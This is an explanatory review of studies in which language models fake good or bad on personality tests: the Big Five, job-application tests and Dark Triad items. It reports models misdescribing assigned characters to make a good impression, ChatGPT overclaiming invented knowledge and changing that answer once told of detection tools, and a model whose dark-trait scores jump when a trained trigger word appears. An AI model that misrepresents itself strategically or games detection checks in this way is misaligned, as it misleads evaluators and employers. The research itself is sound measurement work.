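Cronbach and Gleser proposed measuring the distance between two profiles by squaring their difference on each trait and adding up the squares. Budescu takes the square root of that sum, which gives the ordinary straight-line distance. By this measure, the default profile is 4.47 from the fake-good profile and 2.24 from the fake-bad one. A distance is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible value, so Budescu divides it by that maximum. For five scales from 1 to 5, the maximum is 8.94, so the distance from default to fake-good is exactly half the maximum.

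Correlations also depend on which way each trait is scored. Replacing emotional stability with neuroticism in the table (by subtracting each emotional stability score from 6) changes the correlation between the default and fake-good profiles from 1.00 to -0.68, even though the answers are the same and the distance is still 4.47.

Correlation can also fail in the opposite direction, and this is the more likely problem for a model that describes itself very favourably. Suppose its default scores on the five traits are 4.8, 4.9, 4.7, 4.9 and 4.8, and its fake-good scores are 4.9, 4.8, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.9. The profiles are nearly identical and only 0.28 apart, but they correlate at -0.87, because the traits differ only slightly within each profile and those small differences happen to run in opposite directions.

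Correlation is still useful for some questions, such as whether two people describe someone as having the same strengths and weaknesses, where shape may be what matters. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* uses it because it usually performs almost as well as more elaborate indices of agreement. A researcher can also separate the components by calculating the distance three times: from the raw scores, after subtracting each profile's own average, and after also equalizing the scatter. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* did this for college students. About half had changed notably by the first two measures, but only 35% by the third, so much of the change was not in the shape of their profiles. In the table above, the distance between default and fake-good falls from 4.47 to zero once each profile's average is subtracted,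 so the two profiles differ only in level.

Distances and correlations are also both subject to what Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive*, call the normative-desirability confound. The average person's profile is fairly favourable, so anyone who resembles the average will also resemble an ideal profile to some extent. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the average human profile from two profiles before comparing them. In a faking study, that would remove some of the favourableness the researcher wants to measure, so it seems better to leave the scores unadjusted and calculate the same distance for honest human answers as a comparison.

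### Ceilings, narrow ranges and refusals

A score near the end of a scale has little room to shift, which limits every measure described so far. In the invented example of closeness, agreeableness rose by 0.3 points under the fake-good instruction and extraversion by 0.9. But agreeableness could have risen by only 0.4 points and extraversion by 1.5, so agreeableness rose by 75% of the possible amount and extraversion by 60%. The model therefore faked agreeableness much less than extraversion when judged by the raw shift, but more when judged by the share of available room.

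The default agreeableness score could fall nine times as far as it could rise, which is also a far greater imbalance than Liu and Zhang's students had. That imbalance largely explains why the fake-bad shift, a drop of 3.3 points, was eleven times the fake-good shift.

Ceiling effects tend to raise closeness. If the default and fake-good scores are both 5.0, closeness is 1 for any lower fake-bad score. The model may already present itself as favorably by default as it does when faking good, or the questionnaire may not offer a better answer. Using statements that are harder to agree with could help distinguish these explanations. On these, the same model might score 3.9 by default, 4.9 when faking good and 1.2 when faking bad, which would lower its closeness to 0.73.

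A narrow faking range makes closeness unstable. On a ten-statement scale, changing one answer by one point moves the average by 0.1, which changes closeness by less than 0.03 if the range is 3.6 points but by 0.25 if the range is 0.4 points. Closeness should therefore always appear with the default, fake-good and fake-bad scores, and repeated runs are needed to show how much each score varies.

When closeness is near 1, errors in the fake-bad score change it much less than errors in the default or fake-good score. If the model had faked bad less thoroughly and scored 2.3 for agreeableness instead of 1.3, closeness would have fallen only from 0.92 to 0.88. If its fake-good score had been 4.7 instead of 4.9, closeness would have risen to 0.97.

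Refusing to fake bad lowers a model's closeness score. If the model ignores the instruction and repeats its default answers, its fake-bad score is also 4.6 and closeness drops from 0.92 to 0. If it ignores the instruction in half its runs, its average fake-bad score is 2.95 and closeness is 0.85. If it responds to the instruction by answering slightly more favourably than usual, at 4.7, closeness is -0.5. These results are perverse, because a model that keeps giving favourable answers appears to be far from its fake-good profile.

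A model might also refuse to give any numbers. If a fake-bad study resent the prompt after every unusable reply, as Okada and colleagues do, it would discard these refusals. Researchers need to count refusals separately and calculate closeness only from runs in which the model followed the instruction.

One of Budescu's indices can partly check the closeness value because it does not need a fake-bad score. It takes one profile as the standard, here the fake-good one, and divides the default profile's distance from it by the largest possible distance from it. Models A and B, the invented pair from the start of the report, have the same default and fake-good scores for neuroticism (2.0 and 1.5), but model B barely moved when told to fake bad. Their closeness values are 0.85 and 0.29. Budescu's index is 0.14 for both, or 0.86 when subtracted from 1 so that higher means closer. The two methods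 give similar results for model A, which used nearly the whole scale, but not for model B, because Budescu's index is calculated as if model B could have gone all the way to 5, and nothing in its answers showed that it could. A gap that large is a reason to read the model's fake-bad replies before interpreting either number.

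## Models told to look good

In late December 2025, Okada and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to nine language models, asking for honest answers in one condition and impressive ones in the other. Three models came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). The experiment closely follows the design of faking studies in people, except that the models answered as 50 invented characters, while human participants have personalities of their own.

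### Fifty characters, two instructions, two formats

Every prompt began with a statement that the model was the respondent. Five sentences followed, one for each Big Five trait, listing adjectives that suited the character's level on that trait. Words such as "extremely", "very" and "a bit" showed how strongly the adjectives applied. The model was then instructed to answer all questions as that person would.

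The model then received one of two instructions, which Okada and colleagues took from Furnham's 1997 study of faking on the Big Five. The honest instruction was to "present yourself as you really are". The fake-good instruction was to give "a really good impression" and to show oneself "in the best possible light". Neither mentioned a job, so a model had to go by what people in general admire. Liu and Zhang's students, by contrast, had to guess what a hiring organization would like, and they seem to have disagreed.

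Each prompt ended with the question. In the rated format, the model judged each of 60 statements on a seven-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate. In the paired format, the same statements appeared as 30 pairs, and the model chose which one described it better and by how much, with 4 meaning "about the same". Every model played every character under both instructions and in both formats, giving 900 completed questionnaires per format and 81,000 answers in all. The published prompts contain a single statement or a single pair, so the effect that Salecha and colleagues found when many statements share a prompt should not arise. Each character answered once per condition at the companies' default settings, so random variation in a model's output counts as part of the difference between characters.

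### How the pairs were made hard to fake

Okada and colleagues wanted pairs of statements that were about equally flattering. They started with 100 IPIP statements and dropped two about voting, which depends on politics and eligibility as well as personality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement's desirability 30 times, and the average of the 60 ratings became its score. An optimization program then searched for the 30 pairs with the smallest gaps in desirability. Each pair had to combine two different traits, with each trait appearing 12 times and each combination three times.

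The resulting match is very tight. The average gap is 0.03 on a nine-point scale, and the largest is 0.18. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party (extraversion) | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (openness) | 6.45 |
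| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.63 |
| Don't see things through (low conscientiousness) | 1.52 | Am often down in the dumps (neuroticism) | 1.50 |

A respondent who is kind but easily rattled has no trouble answering the first pair honestly, while someone who only wants to impress gains nothing from either choice.

GPT-5 and Gemini rated the statements and also took the test, so the pairs are evenly matched according to two of the nine respondents. Their average ratings correlated at 0.993, so similar models would probably rate the statements in much the same way, but the Claude models supplied no ratings. People might also notice differences that the raters missed. The raters' correlation of 0.95 with human judgements came from single adjectives, and it allows gaps much larger than 0.03.

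### From answers to latent scores

The simplest way to score rated statements is to average the ratings. This treats a 6 on one statement as equal to a 6 on any other, although nearly everybody rates some statements highly. Latent scoring accounts for these differences with a statistical model, which estimates how strongly the ratings of each statement depend on its trait and how much of the trait a respondent typically needs before choosing a given number. The model also estimates each respondent's trait level from all the answers together. Agreement with a statement that most respondents reject then counts as stronger evidence than agreement with one that most accept.

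For a rated statement, Okada and colleagues use an established formula called the graded response model. Written for one respondent and one statement, it gives the probability of an answer of k or higher:

P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^-(aθ - κ_k))

θ is the respondent's level on the trait, with 0 as the average. a describes how sharply answers to the statement depend on the trait, and it is negative for a reverse-scored statement. The threshold κ_k rises with k, because a 7 takes more of the trait than a 6 does. Suppose a is 2 and the threshold for answering 6 or 7 is 1. An average respondent then gives one of those answers 27% of the time, compared with 73% for a respondent one unit above average and 5% for a respondent one unit below.

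A pair works in a similar way, except that the answer depends on a difference. Each statement has a pull on the respondent, equal to its own a multiplied by the respondent's level on the trait it measures. The quantity that replaces aθ in the formula is

η = (pull of the right statement - pull of the left statement) / √2

and the larger it is, the more strongly the respondent favours the right-hand statement.

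For each format, Okada and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all 900 questionnaires, which put every score on the same scale. A conscientiousness score of 1 therefore means the same for GPT-5 nano faking as for Claude Opus 4.5 answering honestly. The scale has no natural zero, so the statistical model places zero near the average of the respondents it is fitted to. If the researchers had fitted the honest and fake-good answers separately, each set would have averaged about zero and the shift between them would have disappeared.

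That holds only if the statements work in the same way under both instructions and for all nine models. There is some reason to doubt this, since ten neuroticism statements moved to a different place on the scale when Liu and Zhang's students faked. If the same happens with models, part of an apparent change in trait level is a change in how the answers relate to the trait. The statistical model also treats a character's honest and faked questionnaires as if two unrelated respondents had filled them in, a limitation that Okada and colleagues acknowledge.

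### Large shifts on ratings, small ones on pairs

On rated statements, all nine models shifted in the favourable direction on all five traits when told to look good. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness rose, and neuroticism fell. Okada and colleagues describe this as a general movement towards desirability rather than a subtle change in particular traits. Averaged over the traits, most models shifted by more than a d_z of 0.5, the level above which they advise against using a format.

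On the matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, and their average over the traits typically fell to 0.5 or below. But with only 50 characters, the margin of error on each d_z is about ±0.28, so an estimate near zero does not rule out a true shift above 0.2, the study's limit for a negligible shift. Okada and colleagues accept that some models still shifted enough to matter.

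Every model shifted less on the pairs than on ratings, and the drop was largest for the models that had shifted most on ratings. Okada and colleagues take this as a sign that matching and comparison together restrain faking. The evidence for that is weak, because if the pairs bring every model's shift close to zero, the models that started highest will necessarily drop the most. A model's size did not reliably predict the result. Some small models barely shifted on pairs, while some large ones shifted in both formats.

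When the characters answered honestly, scores from pairs usually followed their assigned trait levels less closely than scores from rated statements did. Most models still reached a correlation of at least 0.5 on pairs, which Okada and colleagues call acceptable, with 0.7 or more counting as strong. At 0.5, the scores account for only a quarter of the variation among the characters, so they still carry some information about the characters but would be a poor basis for describing any one of them. The comparison somewhat favors rated statements, which supplied twice as many answers.

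Neither format was a difficult test of comprehension. The prompt describes a character with trait adjectives, and the questionnaire items describe the same traits in slightly different words. A model can do well in the honest condition with little more than the ability to connect "anxious" with "Worry about things".

### What a small shift on pairs means

Models given matched pairs may still be faking, because the way the pairs are built can hide it. Each of the 30 pairs joins two statements from the favourable ends of their traits or two from the unfavourable ends, which is more or less necessary for them to be equally desirable. If a character becomes more admirable on all five traits by the same amount, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both fit it better. The difference between how well they fit hardly changes, so the model gives the same answer.

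This makes the pairs hard to fake, but it also means that they carry little information about how favourable a character is overall, whether the favourableness is faked or real. When answers carry little information, a statistical model of this kind gives estimates close to its starting assumption, which here is that respondents are average. It would do so for both the honest and the faked questionnaires, so the estimated shift would be small however much the AI model faked its answers.

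Answers to the pairs still contain some information about the overall level, because statements differ in how strongly they depend on their traits. The answers can also change when the instruction affects some traits more than others. For example, if it raises conscientiousness more than openness, answers to pairs that compare the two should change. Such uneven effects may explain the shifts that some models still showed on pairs.

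The recovery check can't rule out this problem. Okada and colleagues built human-like correlations into their characters, so a calm character is more likely than average to be conscientious and kind as well. Given those correlations, a hypothetical questionnaire that measured each character's relative strengths and weaknesses perfectly, but measured nothing about how admirable the character was overall, would still produce scores that correlate with the assigned levels at about 0.74 on every trait. That is above the study's threshold for strong recovery, even though the questionnaire would not detect the change that the fake-good instruction produced on rated statements.

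The average shift can also be zero when individual answers change a lot. If a model responded to the fake-good instruction by choosing "about the same" for all 30 pairs, its answers would no longer reflect the assigned characters at all. Scores for characters who were kinder than they were calm would move one way and scores for those who were calmer than they were kind would move the other, so the average would change little. Comparing the faked scores with the assigned levels would reveal this, but when Okada and colleagues plot recovery against the size of the shift, they use recovery from the honest answers.

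So the paired format limits how much an instruction to look good can raise average scores, which helps anyone who needs scores that resist such prompts. But a small shift in scores is no evidence about whether a model describes its character more truthfully when it answers pairs.

### An assigned character as the baseline

Okada and colleagues used characters because the recovery check needed known trait levels and because assigning characters imitates how models take on varied personas for users.

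The characters also give researchers a known truth to check answers against, which human experiments cannot do. Nobody knows how conscientious Liu and Zhang's students really were, so their honest answers had to stand in for the truth. A character's traits are set by the prompt. If the prompt describes someone as extremely anxious and the model denies that this person gets stressed easily, the denial is false by the standard the researcher set. The score changes on rated statements therefore show that all nine models will misdescribe a character they have just been given when the prompt asks for a good impression.

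When a model answers as itself, there is no such description to check its answers against. Okada and colleagues treat questionnaire scores only as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts and make no claim about inner dispositions. On that view, the instruction to "present yourself as you really are" is clear when the model plays a character but much less clear when it answers as itself.

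The disadvantage is that the experiment doesn't measure the model's default answers. Two models playing a character of average agreeableness could both score 4.0 on the seven-point scale when honest and 6.5 when told to impress. With no character assigned, one might rate itself 6.4 and the other 4.5. The first model's default score would be 0.1 points below its score when playing someone trying to impress, and the second's would be 2.0 points below, but the experiment would give identical results for both.

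A large shift from an assigned character can therefore occur whether the model's default answers are close to ideal or far from it. If they are close, repeating the experiment without characters would produce only a small shift, because of a ceiling effect.

The prompts also ask the model both to answer as the described person would and to make the best possible impression, and these requests can conflict. A model might answer as a blunt and disorganized person would when trying to impress, giving an imperfect performance, or it might drop the character and give ideal answers. The first approach is more faithful to the character and would usually produce a smaller shift. The size of the shift therefore depends on how closely the model keeps to the role as well as on how strongly it responds to the request to look good, and two models could differ for either reason.

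Even the honest answers may be too favourable. A model asked to portray an unpleasant character truthfully might soften it, for instance by making a cruel person merely blunt. That would raise the baseline and make the fake-good shift look smaller than it is. The correlation with assigned levels would not reveal this, because adding the same amount to every character's score leaves a correlation unchanged. The average honest score would not reveal it either, because the zero of the latent scale depends on the honest and faked questionnaires together and does not correspond to the zero of the scale the researchers used to assign the characters' levels.

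### The comparison with people

Okada and colleagues compare their results with the human averages from Speer and colleagues and describe the models' shifts on rated statements as comparable in size. They warn that the human studies used various questionnaires and scoring methods and did not always control desirability explicitly, whereas all the model results come from one tightly controlled design.

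The warning matters most for the pairs. People told to fake on forced-choice questionnaires shift by 0.41 on average, while many of the models' shifts on pairs were close to zero. The difference may come from the questionnaires. An ordinary forced-choice questionnaire may contain many pairs in which one statement is visibly more attractive, which people can exploit when faking. On these 30 pairs, people might shift as little as the models did, so the figures don't show that models are worse at faking this kind of test. Okada and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questionnaire and scoring the answers with the same statistical model.

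### The same job application for models and people

Researchers who study hiring had already made a more direct comparison. An applicant can paste a job description and a personality test into a chatbot and ask for the best answers, so employers need to know how good those answers are compared with the ones applicants make up themselves.

Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the commercial writing assistant Jasper, and Google's Bard. They gave each system a job description and told it to fake the best response to it. They compared the results with those of students who had earlier taken the same tests, also under instructions to fake. One test used rated statements, which are easy to fake, and the other used a forced-choice format.

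Most of the systems did at least as well as the students on the easy test, and most had more trouble with the harder one. GPT-4 did best, scoring on average above 99.6% of the students on the easy test and above 91.8% on the harder one. In an interview for Canadian HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?*, Phillips put GPT-4 at the 85th percentile for extraversion and the 98th for conscientiousness. She did not say which test she meant, but it was probably the harder one, since the two figures average 91.5.

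The more striking figure is less informative, because a respondent can get a near-perfect score on rated statements by choosing the most flattering answer every time. People told to fake usually choose much less extreme answers, so a model that always picks the most flattering one will outscore almost everyone without knowing anything special about the job. The students may have held back because they thought perfect answers would look suspicious, or because they weren't trying very hard.

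Forced-choice tests require more judgement, because respondents have to choose between attractive answers and need some idea of what the employer values. GPT-4's result on this harder test is therefore better evidence of skill. The difference between its scores on the two traits fits this interpretation, because almost any employer wants a conscientious worker, while the right amount of extraversion depends on the job.

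A contest like this compares only faked scores, so it doesn't show how much the instruction changed a model's answers. GPT-4 would have done equally well whether its default answers were already ideal for the job or the instruction had transformed them. The study dates from 2023, so its ranking of the four systems is now of historical interest only.

Hogrefe, which sells personality tests and advice on preventing faking, describes two papers by Phillips and Robie in its 2025 white paper *Faking Personality Assessment*. In the first, when the researchers reset a model before each question so that it could not draw on earlier context, its answers were less precisely tailored to the job. This suggests that some of the models' success depended on having the relevant information in context. In the second, models did worse on integrity than on traits such as conscientiousness, and forced-choice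 questions made of whole phrases were especially hard to fake. Hogrefe attributes the weakness on integrity to the models' training data but does not test that explanation.

### When people kept up with ChatGPT

People did better in a later study, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which consisted of two experiments on job-relevant traits. Each compared 100 working adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, with 100 runs of ChatGPT. ChatGPT could manipulate the tests to some extent, but without coaching it did not consistently outdo the people.

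The results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the newer study tested working adults instead of students. Working adults have probably applied for more jobs and may know better what employers reward. The tests and traits also differed, and the version of ChatGPT may have too. The newer study weakens any general claim that models fake better than people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's earlier success was a fluke.

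The human sample also includes a hundred people's ideas of how to impress, some good and some bad, while the ChatGPT runs mostly repeat a single idea. Rewording the prompt might move ChatGPT's average by more than the current gap between the ChatGPT and human averages.

Robie and colleagues also tested whether two kinds of check could detect the faking. On an impression-management scale, respondents answer questions about admirable but unlikely conduct. On an overclaiming questionnaire, they say how familiar they are with various people, places or things, some of which do not exist. Claiming to know the invented ones raises a respondent's bias score. According to Hogrefe, both the people and ChatGPT in the coached condition learned that the assessment contained tools for detecting faking.

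Coaching made little difference to impression-management scores for ChatGPT or the people, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming. According to Hogrefe, the two groups then no longer differed meaningfully in overclaiming, which implies that ChatGPT had claimed more false knowledge than the people did before it was coached.

ChatGPT's claims to know invented things evidently depended in part on what the prompt seemed to reward. If it had made them only because it could not tell invented things from real ones, being told about a detection tool should not have lowered its bias score much. The lower score does not show that ChatGPT learned to spot the inventions, though, because the score would also have fallen if ChatGPT had simply become more cautious about claiming to know anything.

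The same coaching left impression management almost unchanged, and the reason is less clear. Perhaps an overclaiming questionnaire is easy to recognize because a list of unfamiliar names is unusual in a personality test. Impression management items, such as statements about never swearing or never losing one's temper, look much like the rest of the questionnaire, and the flattering answer is also the one the instruction asks for. A respondent would have to work out which virtues are too good to be believed. The people in the experiment, who had the same warning, did this no better than ChatGPT.

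## Models given incentives or orders to show or hide antisocial traits

In the model experiments described so far, researchers asked the models to look good. In September 2026, Popa and colleagues tested both looking good and looking bad, using the three Dark Triad traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They tested seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemma 3, xAI's Grok 4.3, Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The main experiment used implicit framing, with no instruction to fake. In a smaller experiment, they then ordered the same models to look bad.

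### A test made of requests for advice

The questions came from TRAIT, a personality test for language models that Lee, Lim and colleagues introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). They wanted an alternative to human questionnaires partly because models often refuse to answer those. When eight models could reply freely to the Short Dark Triad, a 27-statement human questionnaire, they refused 46% of the time, often saying that an AI has no personal traits. On TRAIT's Dark Triad questions, they refused 3% of the time.

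Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand 71 statements from two human questionnaires into 1,600 more specific descriptions of behaviour. GPT-4 then wrote five scenarios for each description, based on a large database of everyday situations. This produced 8,000 questions, 1,000 for each of the Big Five and Dark Triad traits. Each question has four possible answers, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it.

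*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how training text affects models' behaviour, includes an example question for psychopathy. Someone asks whether it is okay to destroy Fatme's business as payback for damage to their own. The low-psychopathy answers are to talk to Fatme directly and to improve one's own business. The high-psychopathy answers are to hack into Fatme's systems and to spread rumours about the business.

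A model's score for a trait is the share of questions on which it picks a high answer. Half the answers to each question are high, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%. Two graduate students with a background in psychology judged whether answers to 200 of the questions were high or low, and their judgments matched the intended labels 97.5% of the time.

The person in each scenario wants to know what to do, so the model gives advice. Popa and colleagues call their baseline condition "self-assessment", but recommending that someone hack a rival is not a claim about the model's own character. The test therefore measures self-presentation only indirectly, through the kind of adviser the model appears to be. That is reasonable for a job interview, where bad advice would make a bad impression, but less suitable for a respondent who is supposed to look mentally impaired.

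### Four situations with something at stake

Alongside the baseline prompt, with its promise of privacy, Popa and colleagues used four prompts that describe a formal psychological evaluation, with these stakes:

| | Job | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to look good | A post at a leading psychological treatment centre | A review of the respondent's readiness for looser custody and a return to society |
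| Reason to look bad | A senior post leading a restructuring that will hurt employees | A choice between harsh imprisonment and clinical treatment for reduced responsibility |

The term "fake-bad" is awkward for the restructuring job, because a candidate who acts ruthless to win a job that seems to need ruthlessness is trying to make a good impression on the employer. Popa and colleagues count this as faking bad because people generally dislike the traits that give the candidate an advantage.

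Unlike the other conditions, the baseline promises privacy and describes no situation. If models gave kinder advice whenever a prompt mentioned an evaluation, whatever its purpose, all four scores would fall relative to the baseline. This would make the fake-good effect look larger than it is and hide part of the fake-bad effect. Popa and colleagues could have checked for this by adding an evaluation in which neither kind of answer was advantageous.

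### Counting the answers that changed

The simplest measure of the effect is the change in percentage points, which is the score in a given situation minus the baseline score. A model that goes from 12% to 22% has risen by 10 points. But with 1,000 answers, this could mean that 100 changed from low to high and none from high to low, or that 150 changed from low to high and 50 from high to low.

Popa and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether such a change could be due to chance. The test suits questions that a respondent answers twice. It ignores answers that stayed the same and compares the split between increases and decreases with what coin tosses would produce. If 150 answers went up and 50 went down, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. If three went up and none went down, the score rose by only 0.3 points, and a split at least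 that uneven would occur by chance one time in four, so the result is not significant.

Comparing seven models on three traits in four situations required 84 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of these would look significant even if no prompt had any effect. Popa and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

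They also calculated an index of direction and strength, Q_M, in two steps:

OR_M = (answers that went up + 0.5) / (answers that went down + 0.5)

Q_M = (OR_M - 1) / (OR_M + 1)

The added halves prevent division by zero. Q_M runs from -1, when the changes are overwhelmingly downward, to 1, when they are overwhelmingly upward. With 150 up and 50 down, OR_M is 150.5 / 50.5, or 2.98, and Q_M is 0.50. With three up and none down, which could easily be chance, OR_M is 3.5 / 0.5, or 7, and Q_M is higher, at 0.75.

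The reason is clearer when the two steps are combined, which gives

Q_M = (up - down) / (up + down + 1)

This formula includes only answers that changed, so Q_M measures how one-sided the changes were, but not how many of the 1,000 answers changed. The table compares five invented cases.

| Answers up | Answers down | Change in points | p-value before correction | Q_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 50 | 70.0 | below 0.001 | 0.87 |
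| 150 | 50 | 10.0 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

This is most misleading when a model gives few or no high answers at baseline. If it gives none, its answers can only change upwards. If a new prompt altered ten of them for a reason unrelated to faking, Q_M would be 0.91 and the result would be significant before correction. That Q_M is higher than the one for the model in the first row, which went from mostly benign to mostly antisocial advice.

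Decreases have a similar problem. If a model gives five high answers at baseline and none afterwards, Q_M is -0.83, although the score fell by only half a point. McNemar's test can't find that fall significant, because five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Real baselines can be even lower. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the psychopathy questions without assigning a personality, it chose a high answer on 0.3% of them.

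The change in points is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect. The tests probably also overstate statistical significance, because they treat all 1,000 answers as independent. TRAIT has five scenarios for each description of behaviour, and answers to related scenarios may well change together.

### What the implied incentives changed

At baseline, the median score across the seven models was highest for Machiavellianism and lower for narcissism. Most psychopathy scores were close to zero, though a few models scored much higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also found lower scores for psychopathy than for the other two traits when older models answered the Short Dark Triad, so the pattern is not unique to TRAIT.

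| Situation | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Job, reason to look good | Most models fell | All seven fell, some only slightly |
| Court, reason to look good | Smaller falls, with a few models unchanged or slightly up | Mostly small falls, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 rose |
| Job, reason to look bad | Most models rose | Some rose, many barely changed or fell |
| Court, reason to look bad | Mixed | Some rose, many barely changed or fell |

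Popa and colleagues conclude that the models may respond more readily to cues that favour desirable answers than to cues that favour undesirable ones. They base this on the fake-good changes being more consistent in direction. These changes could not be very large, because low scores have little room to fall. Mistral Large 3 had a relatively high baseline psychopathy score and reduced it substantially in both fake-good situations, so the small changes in other models' psychopathy scores are at least partly a floor effect.

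The job situations generally changed the scores more than the court situations did. Popa and colleagues suggest that a job application is a clearer and more familiar reason for presenting oneself strategically. But they used only one job and one court case in each direction, so the difference may be due to the particular job and case chosen. For example, the scores might have fallen less for a warehouse job, where an applicant has less reason to seem kind than when applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre.

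### Direct orders to look bad

The weak fake-bad results could mean that the models were unable to give antisocial answers. To test this, Popa and colleagues kept the job and court scenarios but added an order to the model in each. In the job scenario, it had to project a "ruthless strategic profile" and show that it was ready to harm employees. In the court scenario, it had to simulate severe deficits to appear "seriously psychologically impaired" and get treatment instead of punishment.

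In the job situation, most models' scores rose by more than 70 percentage points on both Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy scores also rose a lot in several models, though the increases varied more. The court order produced smaller but still substantial increases on all three traits.

Confused or random answering would give a score of about 50%, so it can't explain a rise of more than 70 points. The court results are harder to interpret, because a model simulating severe deficits might choose answers haphazardly. If its baseline score were 10%, haphazard answers alone would raise it by about 40 points, which would look like increased psychopathy even though the model had no preference for callous advice. Popa and colleagues could test this with TRAIT's Big Five questions. Haphazard answers should move those scores towards 50% too, while consistently callous answers should push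 agreeableness well below 50%.

A questionnaire about symptoms would be a better test of feigned impairment. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares models that play psychiatric patients with people told to feign illness, and finds that each of the models' answers is close to the severity the prompt implies. The models were not told to fake, but the comparison shows what a more suitable test might look like.

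Popa and colleagues wanted to make the incentive explicit without specifying how each trait should appear, but the job order's phrase "ruthless strategic profile" is nearly a definition of Machiavellianism. The implied version doesn't include the phrase, so the two versions differ in content as well as directness. Simply ordering the model to make a bad impression would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

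Earlier results show that naming a trait in the prompt can greatly change a model's score. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 to be high in Machiavellianism, its score averaged 98.8%, compared with 11.0% when they assigned no personality. For narcissism, the figures were 99.4% and 7.5%. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that after prompts containing a few examples of extraversion, nearly all answers in an open-ended version of TRAIT got the top rating for that trait. Large increases are therefore expected when a prompt describes the desired character, and they provide little evidence about how models respond to incentives.

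Such prompts can affect more than questionnaire answers. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), assigning different levels of conscientiousness and agreeableness changed safety benchmark results by 20 to 40 percentage points. Popa and colleagues did not test whether their orders had any effect outside TRAIT.

They also did not directly order the models to look good, so it is impossible to tell whether the models follow an order to look bad more or less readily than an order to look good. Any estimate of how close the models' baseline answers are to their fake-good answers would also mix the effects of an implied incentive to look good with those of an explicit order to look bad.

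### Missing answers

When given implied incentives, models typically failed to give a usable answer to less than 2% of questions. Under direct orders, the figure was generally below 3%, with three exceptions. Qwen 2.5 left out 12.0% of its answers on psychopathy. Grok 4.3 left out between 7.5% and 20.9%, depending on the trait, when ordered to appear impaired in court. GPT-4.1 left out between 37.4% and 61.1%, particularly in the court situation. Popa and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms blocked these answers.

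Among the answers GPT-4.1 gave, the increases were some of the largest in the study, but this result depends heavily on how researchers treat missing answers. Suppose GPT-4.1 left 611 of 1,000 questions unanswered and chose a high answer on 350 of the other 389. Its score would be 90% if missing answers were ignored, but 35% if each one counted as a refusal to give antisocial advice. From a baseline of 10%, the rise would be 80 points by the first method and 25 by the second.

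Both methods are valid. The first measures how the model answers when it complies, and the second measures how often it gives antisocial advice at all. The first is also open to selection bias, because if the missing answers were mostly to the most disturbing questions, the remaining ones would show how the model handles milder cases. Reporting both figures, along with the baseline score on the questions the model answered both times, would avoid this problem.

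Unusable answers are a common difficulty with this test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses TRAIT, counts only well-formatted answers.

### Ambiguous incentives or training

Popa and colleagues suggest that the implied fake-bad situations had a weak effect because the incentives may have been ambiguous or because training may have discouraged antisocial answers. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

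The prompts are good evidence that the incentives were ambiguous. An employer planning a painful restructuring might want someone ruthless or someone who can handle it decently. Either way, advising a stranger to hack a competitor is unlikely to help a candidate. The court scenario is even less suited to eliciting antisocial answers, because a defendant who wants treatment needs to appear ill, not manipulative or callous. A court might well punish a callous defendant more severely, so a model that lowered its Dark Triad scores could be responding sensibly to the incentive. Popa and colleagues mention this possibility, which is enough to explain the mixed court results without assuming any reluctance by the models.

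There is also evidence that training affects the scores. Lee and colleagues compared Llama 2, a model trained only to predict text, with a version that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and suitable replies. The psychopathy score fell from 56.6% to 6.8% after tuning. The original score was close to what random choices would give, so the training turned nearly indiscriminate answers into mostly benign ones rather than removing a callous character. This helps explain why baselines are low, but it doesn't show that the tuned model would resist an incentive to answer differently.

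Outright refusals cannot explain the weak effect, since models left out so few answers when the incentives were only implied. Training had not made the models incapable of antisocial answers either, because they gave such answers when directly ordered to. But a direct order both clarifies what the situation rewards and gives permission. A model trained to behave well unless a user requests otherwise could fully understand an implied incentive, ignore it, and still comply with a direct order.

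*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model whose Dark Triad scores were low by default but rose nearly to the top of the scale when a single invented word appeared in the system prompt. The model had special training linked to that word, so the result is evidence of what training can do rather than of how ordinary models behave.

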